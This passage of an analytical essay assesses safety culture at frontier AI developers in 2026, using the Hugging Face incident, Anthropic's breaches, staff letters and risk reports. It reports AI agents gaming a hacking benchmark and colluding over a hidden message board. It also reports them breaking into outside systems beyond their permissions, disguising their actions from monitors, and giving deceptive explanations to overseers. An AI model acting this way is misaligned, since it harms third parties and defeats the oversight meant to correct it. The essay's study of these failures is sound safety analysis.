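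A budget could also discourage people from speaking up. An engineer who knows that one more report will freeze her colleagues' launch may decide that the agent's instructions were ambiguous and not file it. The hospital units with the most open discussion recorded the most errors, so a strict limit on recorded errors would have punished them for their openness. The developer could base the limit on automatic detection, planted events and random samples, and track voluntary reports separately so that they never count against the team.

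The model may also adapt. If a developer trains its agents to trigger fewer alarms, the agents may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden actions. Keeping some monitors out of training would help the developer notice this.

An error budget is a calculative tool because it manages danger with thresholds and records, but a company could use it proactively by investigating a strange minor event even with 90% of the month's budget left. To make the limits harder to evade, the company could fix them for a year, let embedded evaluators plant the test events, and publish the results. Executives could still raise the limits when a rival released a better model, but they would have to do so publicly.

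## Developers' claims, tested on the incidents of 2026

An error budget would give outsiders a number to check. Without one, they mostly have to rely on what developers say about how careful they are. Several accidents in 2026 made it possible to compare those claims with how the companies handled warnings internally, which is what Hudson's ladder ranks.

### What the developers claim

Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that a careful company at the front of the field can make other companies' models safer too if those rivals copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top". It works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for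 whoever is leading, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with comparable frameworks within nine months. But a written framework is fairly easy to copy, and Anthropic has dropped the demanding part of its own, the pledge to pause.

OpenAI has traditionally argued for iterative deployment, in which it releases its systems in steps, learns from how people use and misuse them, and improves its safeguards before the next release. This assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

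Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm and sets out safeguards for each. The 2025 version warns that one company's security measures do much less good if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

All three positions are compatible with moving quickly, and until 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly argued that they could be both fast and safe. In September Amodei changed his emphasis and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

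OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay for the company that it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. On 22 November he proposed limits that all developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

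### Limits measured in perplexity

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed Pachocki's idea. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that they could also rise as human capabilities grew.

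OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 (lower is better), as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

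Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Pachocki has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning.

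The Hugging Face attack illustrates this last weakness. The model that led it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, but its developers had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. Perplexity would probably not have distinguished the two models very well. OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the "other evaluations" it wants to use alongside perplexity.

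### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some of these may be impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got the answers.

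OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow the warnings by date.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training apparently continued |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
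| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory and overloaded it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alarm revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and investigators connected them to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face |

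Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the alarm on 27 June.

The table shows that detection was only part of the problem. OpenAI's staff saw the message board twice before July, but the company admits that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of it. Those leaders repaired a broken server and treated the agents' access as a security flaw, without realizing that agents meant to be isolated had learned to cooperate. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy, and it also fails Westrum's test of good information.

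The delay may have made the model that led the attack more dangerous. Part of its training took place while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during the run, and that training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. If the team that saw the message board in May had been able to stop the run, the later agents might have been less practised at this.

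The staff warning about poor monitoring did reach executives. According to a New York Times report relayed by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, they replied to the two employees' emails that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Outsiders cannot read the emails in full, but if the report is accurate, this is the clearest case in 2026 of the mechanism behind the pessimistic argument, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason.

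### How OpenAI responded

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, ended it within two days of noticing it. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because some agents had also broken into its internal systems. OpenAI might have taken longer if they hadn't, although Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

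OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that it also informed law enforcement. According to The Record, OpenAI's first statement left out how long the agents had had access and what they had taken. Five weeks later OpenAI published a 37-page report that included warnings it had missed. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report still omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

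The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to test the site's defences. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers who saw the evidence thought it showed more than the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. The Associated Press reports that in September the company disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

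Several of the changes OpenAI made after the attack address what went wrong. It is writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who decides whether to stop the work. Its new 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so catching the same attack again is an easy test. The claim is also less reassuring because an alarm did go off in June.

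### What METR was allowed to investigate

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

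There was far too much evidence for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because in about 7% of the records they assessed, an agent had successfully disguised some of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

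OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside METR's scope, which is the biggest limitation for judging culture. METR learned a great deal about why agents joined the attack but very little about why a person let the June run continue. Almost everything known about that decision comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for much wider access after future incidents, including staff interviews and the ability to search training data.

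### Anthropic's breaches and its risk report

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The earliest break-in was in April. According to Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

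Anthropic either took about three months to discover the first breach or knew about it and said nothing. Late discovery seems more likely, given how soon Anthropic's disclosure followed OpenAI's. If OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to look, the search was reactive, though learning from a rival's accident is still better than waiting for a larger one of its own.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic first attributed the hacking to the faulty set-up and not to misaligned goals in the model. This was too convenient, because the set-up explains how the model could reach a real company but not why it attacked one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later retreated from this claim.

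The company was more forthcoming in its August risk report, which assessed the dangers from its own models in 186 pages. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) describes this as an adjustment for uncertainty that drew on the testing incidents. rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was impressed that the company revealed alarming things it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst.

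A company that discloses its own embarrassing gap is treating bad news much as Westrum's generative organizations do. But nobody noticed the gap for eleven months, and a proactive company is supposed to look for such gaps.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were not automating research, although people are poor at answering such questions accurately. METR also pointed out that research could speed up a lot before AI automated all of it. By November it had concluded that the August report understated how much work had accelerated. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

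If she is right, how long Anthropic takes to acknowledge it will be better evidence of its culture than the wording of the threshold.

There is also some evidence of organized disagreement inside the company. During a 2025 review, Anthropic showed METR its Alignment Stress-Testing Team's unredacted draft critique of the company's risk report. Such disagreement is the kind of conceptual slack Schulman found at Diablo Canyon, and showing the critique to an outsider makes it harder to ignore.

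### Scores for published documents

Outside ratings cover more companies but rely more on paperwork. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

The same month, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other hazardous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, including their risk culture. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

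Low scores like these are informative, since a company that has not written down who may stop a dangerous run probably has not decided. High scores would be less informative, because a document can give an on-call engineer authority to halt a run but cannot show what she will do when an alarm goes off on a Saturday, as one did on 27 June. Both ratings also predate the incidents, and neither could have shown that a sighting in May would fail to reach the people managing an outage in July.

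Dated records of particular warnings are much better evidence, because an assessor can compare when someone first knew with when the decision changed. Companies seldom publish such records until something has gone badly wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an attempt to assess risks before that point, in a pilot covering agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' participation is a good sign, though all four had some control over what METR could publish.

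### The critics and the replies

Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. His deeper objection is to what he calls the operational excellence theory, the belief that competent people and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. He thinks this may work for today's systems but not for ones far more capable than people. If he is right, a race to the top also draws everyone into a race towards superintelligence, and the safety standards it produces are too low to justify that.

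This objection would still apply even if Anthropic reached the generative stage, because the ladder ranks how people handle the dangers they can find. An organization can relay and act on every warning and still build something that nobody knows how to control.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has made a more specific complaint, citing Anthropic's spending on speeding up its own research, its abandoned pledge to pause, the letter to Congress and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the letter and the bill "could have been handled better", in Mowshowitz's summary, but that the right number of mistakes is not zero. He also listed costly decisions Anthropic had made. For instance, it had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Mowshowitz accepts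 that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Others see the talk of danger as a commercial tactic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said companies like Anthropic used questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Albergotti (2025), however, thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

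A company's self-interest is a reason to check its proposals carefully, particularly when it suggests a measure that only it can calculate. But self-interest doesn't easily explain holding back a finished model for four months, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that at least some of the danger was real. Sincere concern still doesn't guarantee caution, because an executive can be worried about AI and tell two employees that the tests have to go ahead.

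### Which rung the evidence supports

| Developer | Stage that fits best | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Reactive in its research systems | Fairly firm, because its own report supplies the dates |
| OpenAI since August | Calculative, with some proactive measures | Weak, because most of the new rules are only months old |
| Anthropic | Calculative, with proactive habits in places | Moderate |
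| Google DeepMind | Calculative on paper | Very weak |

Before July, OpenAI had the alarms, responders and incident plan of a calculative company. It still acted like a reactive one, because it did not change its plans in response to warnings until another company had been harmed. But it was not always reactive, since it had already restricted one long-task model after a sandbox escape that did little harm.

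Anthropic gets the higher rating for its April freeze on faulty training environments, its internal critics and the bad news it published voluntarily. The classifier gap and its late discovery of the breaches keep it from being proactive throughout. The generative stage would require warnings to change decisions routinely, and no public evidence shows this happening at any of these developers.

The ratings are also biased against the companies that publish most. OpenAI looks bad partly because it published the date on which its staff let the run continue. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable timeline of a serious incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff pass on warnings more reliably or the company just keeps them private. Edmondson's study of hospital units had the same problem, since the units with the fewest recorded errors were not necessarily the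 safest.

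## Whether belief in catastrophic risk can replace slack

Many people at frontier AI developers believe their work could kill everyone, which few pilots or refinery workers believe about theirs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

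Most hazardous industries learned caution from accidents. The Navy set up SUBSAFE after 129 people died aboard the Thresher. Perhaps a frontier developer can learn caution without an accident because its staff are already frightened. If so, their wariness might make up for some of the time and people that a race consumes.

### What researchers know about chronic unease

The closest research is on chronic unease, James Reason's term for a lasting wariness about risk, which Hudson thought calculative companies lacked. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, searched for articles that used the term and found descriptions of it in only nine. From these they drew five components:

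- pessimism, or expecting things to fail
- a tendency to worry
- vigilance, or staying alert to signals over long periods
- requisite imagination, or picturing what might go wrong
- flexible thinking, or looking for more than one kind of answer

Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers from the energy sector. Flexible thinking came up most often and requisite imagination least. The managers described unease as good for safety, mixed for their teams, and bad for the business and for themselves. These are managers' impressions, so they cannot show that uneasy managers have fewer accidents.

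Flin, in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, suggests that a moderate amount of unease works best. Managers with too little ignore warnings, while managers with too much may act on impulse or keep changing their minds. She based this relationship on an older theory of stress and decision-making and had no measurements of it. She also thinks companies may have more success choosing uneasy managers than training people to become uneasy.

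Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is certainly pessimistic and probably worries, but that covers only two of the five components. The other three are abilities, which the belief does not supply. Someone terrified of plane crashes may still forget to wear a seat belt in a taxi.

### How the belief could help

An engineer who thinks an escaped agent could start a disaster has good reason to reread an odd line in a log. She also has reason to report it even if that annoys her manager, because a missed promotion is trivial compared with a disaster. Executives who share her fear may accept a late product. Careful people may also want to work at such a company. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

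The belief could also create slack, rather than replace it, in a company that would otherwise have none. A frightened chief executive may hire more reviewers and give them more time, as Amodei says he is doing with the delay to Anthropic's next model.

### How it could backfire

The same fear can justify going faster. Suppose a laboratory thinks it has an even chance of winning the race. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins, or 15% overall. Extra testing would reduce its own risk to 8% but cut its chance of winning to 40%. The overall risk would then be

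0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%.

By the laboratory's own reckoning, the extra testing makes the world slightly less safe.

Greater fear doesn't change the answer. If the laboratory doubles all its risk estimates, the totals become 30% and 30.4%, and it should still skip the testing. The answer depends on how much more dangerous it thinks its rival is. With the original figures, testing is worthwhile only if the laboratory puts the rival's risk below 18%. Two laboratories can each believe that the other is twice as dangerous, and both will then hurry to reduce the risk, even though they can't both be right.

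Marks said companies keep building in part because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. He called this a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

Belief in catastrophic risk can also lead to fatalism. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". An engineer who thinks disaster is coming whatever she does has little reason to delay a launch over a misconfigured server.

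People who fear a distant disaster may also overlook routine lapses. Anthropic's staff had worried for years about AI systems escaping human control, yet the company ran hacking tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Preventing these failures required someone to check a setting, and concern about humanity's future cannot replace routine checks.

Finally, the most worried people may leave. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and complained about its safety culture. In an article about alarmed insiders, Axios reported that a researcher had left Anthropic in February 2026, partly to write poetry. A departure can draw attention to a danger, but the laboratory also loses someone who might have noticed later dangers.

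### Four reviewers

A thought experiment can separate the effects of belief and slack. Two laboratories each give a reviewer three days to check a new model, and two others give ten days. In each pair, one reviewer is convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe and the other is indifferent.

The model shows a dangerous behavior in one of every 300 logs. Each reviewer reads 100 logs a day. The convinced reviewer recognizes the behavior in nine of every ten logs that contain it. The indifferent reviewer skims and recognizes it in three of every ten.

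| Chance of discovering the habit | Three days | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent reviewer | 26% | 63% |
| Convinced reviewer | 59% | 95% |

Belief replaces some slack here, since the convinced reviewer does almost as well in three days as the indifferent one does in ten. But even a reviewer who never missed anything would discover the habit only 63% of the time in three days, because the other 37% of the time it would not appear in any of the 300 logs she had time to read. Extra days would keep raising her chance of finding it by letting her read more logs. Nobody has measured how much belief in catastrophe improves recognition, so the real advantage of belief could be much smaller.

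The convinced reviewer can also start her three days with the strangest logs, work through the weekend, and ask colleagues for help. She can write in her report that three days was not long enough. The indifferent reviewer will probably write that he found no problems, which is true but much less helpful to whoever decides on the release.

An employee who believes the risk is catastrophic still cannot make a two-week test finish by Thursday, and she cannot stop the release unless the company has given her that power. Working weekends also uses up her energy. She may manage it for one launch, but a frontier developer soon has another.

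### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It also says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

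akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy of the signatures, lists 1,134 names and anonymous entries from the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a rough count from that evening, based on LinkedIn staff totals, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, so the percentages are a poor measure of how many people are worried.

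Signing the letter took little defiance. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The letter asks the government to prepare in case a slowdown becomes necessary, so no signatory had to ask an employer to delay anything. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter soft-pedalling. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the milder wording had allowed so many important people to sign.

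Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, but others may only have wanted to avoid online abuse.

The signatories' comments give better evidence about slack. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and that some problems will eventually need more time. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety across the industry gets "reactionary, well intentioned, momentary attention" before everyone returns to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the pace was dangerous yet but had seen it pressure laboratories to cut corners.

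Only 70 people left public comments, and people who felt unhurried had less reason to write one. But these three work at Anthropic, where the largest share of staff signed. If belief were a good replacement for slack, one would expect to see it there. Perez's sprints sound like the convinced reviewer's weekend work.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the letter too. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic, a week after moving from training models to safety research and two months before his shares were due to vest. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake.

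Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger while still working for Anthropic. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon also made a comparison close to the first half of the thought experiment. He thinks OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's have. If belief makes a company handle warnings better, Anthropic should do so, and its April freeze and published bad news suggest that it does, at least somewhat. But its models broke into three organizations, and the company apparently took months to notice. The two companies differ in many other ways. Coxon's description is also one person's impression, and at least one OpenAI employee doesn't fit it. Marcus Williams, who monitors agents there, put the risk of human extinction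 at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Altman agreed with it. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, though Amodei had already signed the July letter.

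An accident seems to have had more influence than either. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had set off a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Many of the people involved had already believed in catastrophic risk for years. If the source is right, that belief was not enough, and these companies needed an accident to make them more cautious, as other industries do.

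Two points limit this argument. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, says attitudes among people he knows at the laboratories began to shift in June, when internal tests showed models becoming more persistent, though he relies on his own conversations. Belief in catastrophic risk may also have made the companies respond more strongly to the accident.

### The November report

On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary, they worried in particular that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

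Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The researchers evidently disagreed with each other as well as with management, although The New Voice of Ukraine presented this as a split between the two groups.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Business Today also reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security. If this was the delay that Amodei announced six days later, Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared, so the publicity did not cause it.

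Anonymity lets people describe things they could lose their jobs for describing, but readers cannot tell how typical those people are. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 staff between them by the LinkedIn figures, so two dozen people is roughly one in 650, and contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. The accounts of the article don't give the number of sources at each company, or how many had seen the models' behaviour themselves. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article gave no executive's reply to the accusation about profit. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders also cannot test the models.

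The fear about safety is fairly well supported anyway, because Hubinger and Marks said similar things under their own names. The fear about profit has weaker support, and the best evidence for it is the New York Times report that OpenAI executives put the release schedule ahead of a staff warning.

### Two readings of open dissent

Staff can speak more freely than they could in 2024, which Westrum would see as a good sign. That year, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, and six of them stayed anonymous. Two years later, a team leader could announce that his employer had no plan for its biggest problem.

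But employees also go public when they have given up on their managers. In a generative company, a worried researcher would tell whoever was planning the release, and the plan would change, so she would seldom need to talk to a journalist. More than two dozen people did talk to one, which suggests that some of them doubted their warnings would change anything inside the company.

How specific a warning is also matters. An engineer on call at a weekend can act on a report that supposedly isolated agents are sharing a message board, but not on the statement that AI may kill everyone. OpenAI's staff had that report in late May, but it did not reach the people who handled the server outage in July. Belief in catastrophe has produced a great many general warnings to governments and the public, but there is much less evidence that it has helped specific warnings reach the people who can act on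 them.

Silence from a lab's staff would not be reassuring either. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing from the July letter. Its staff may be less worried than Anthropic's, or less willing to voice their worries.
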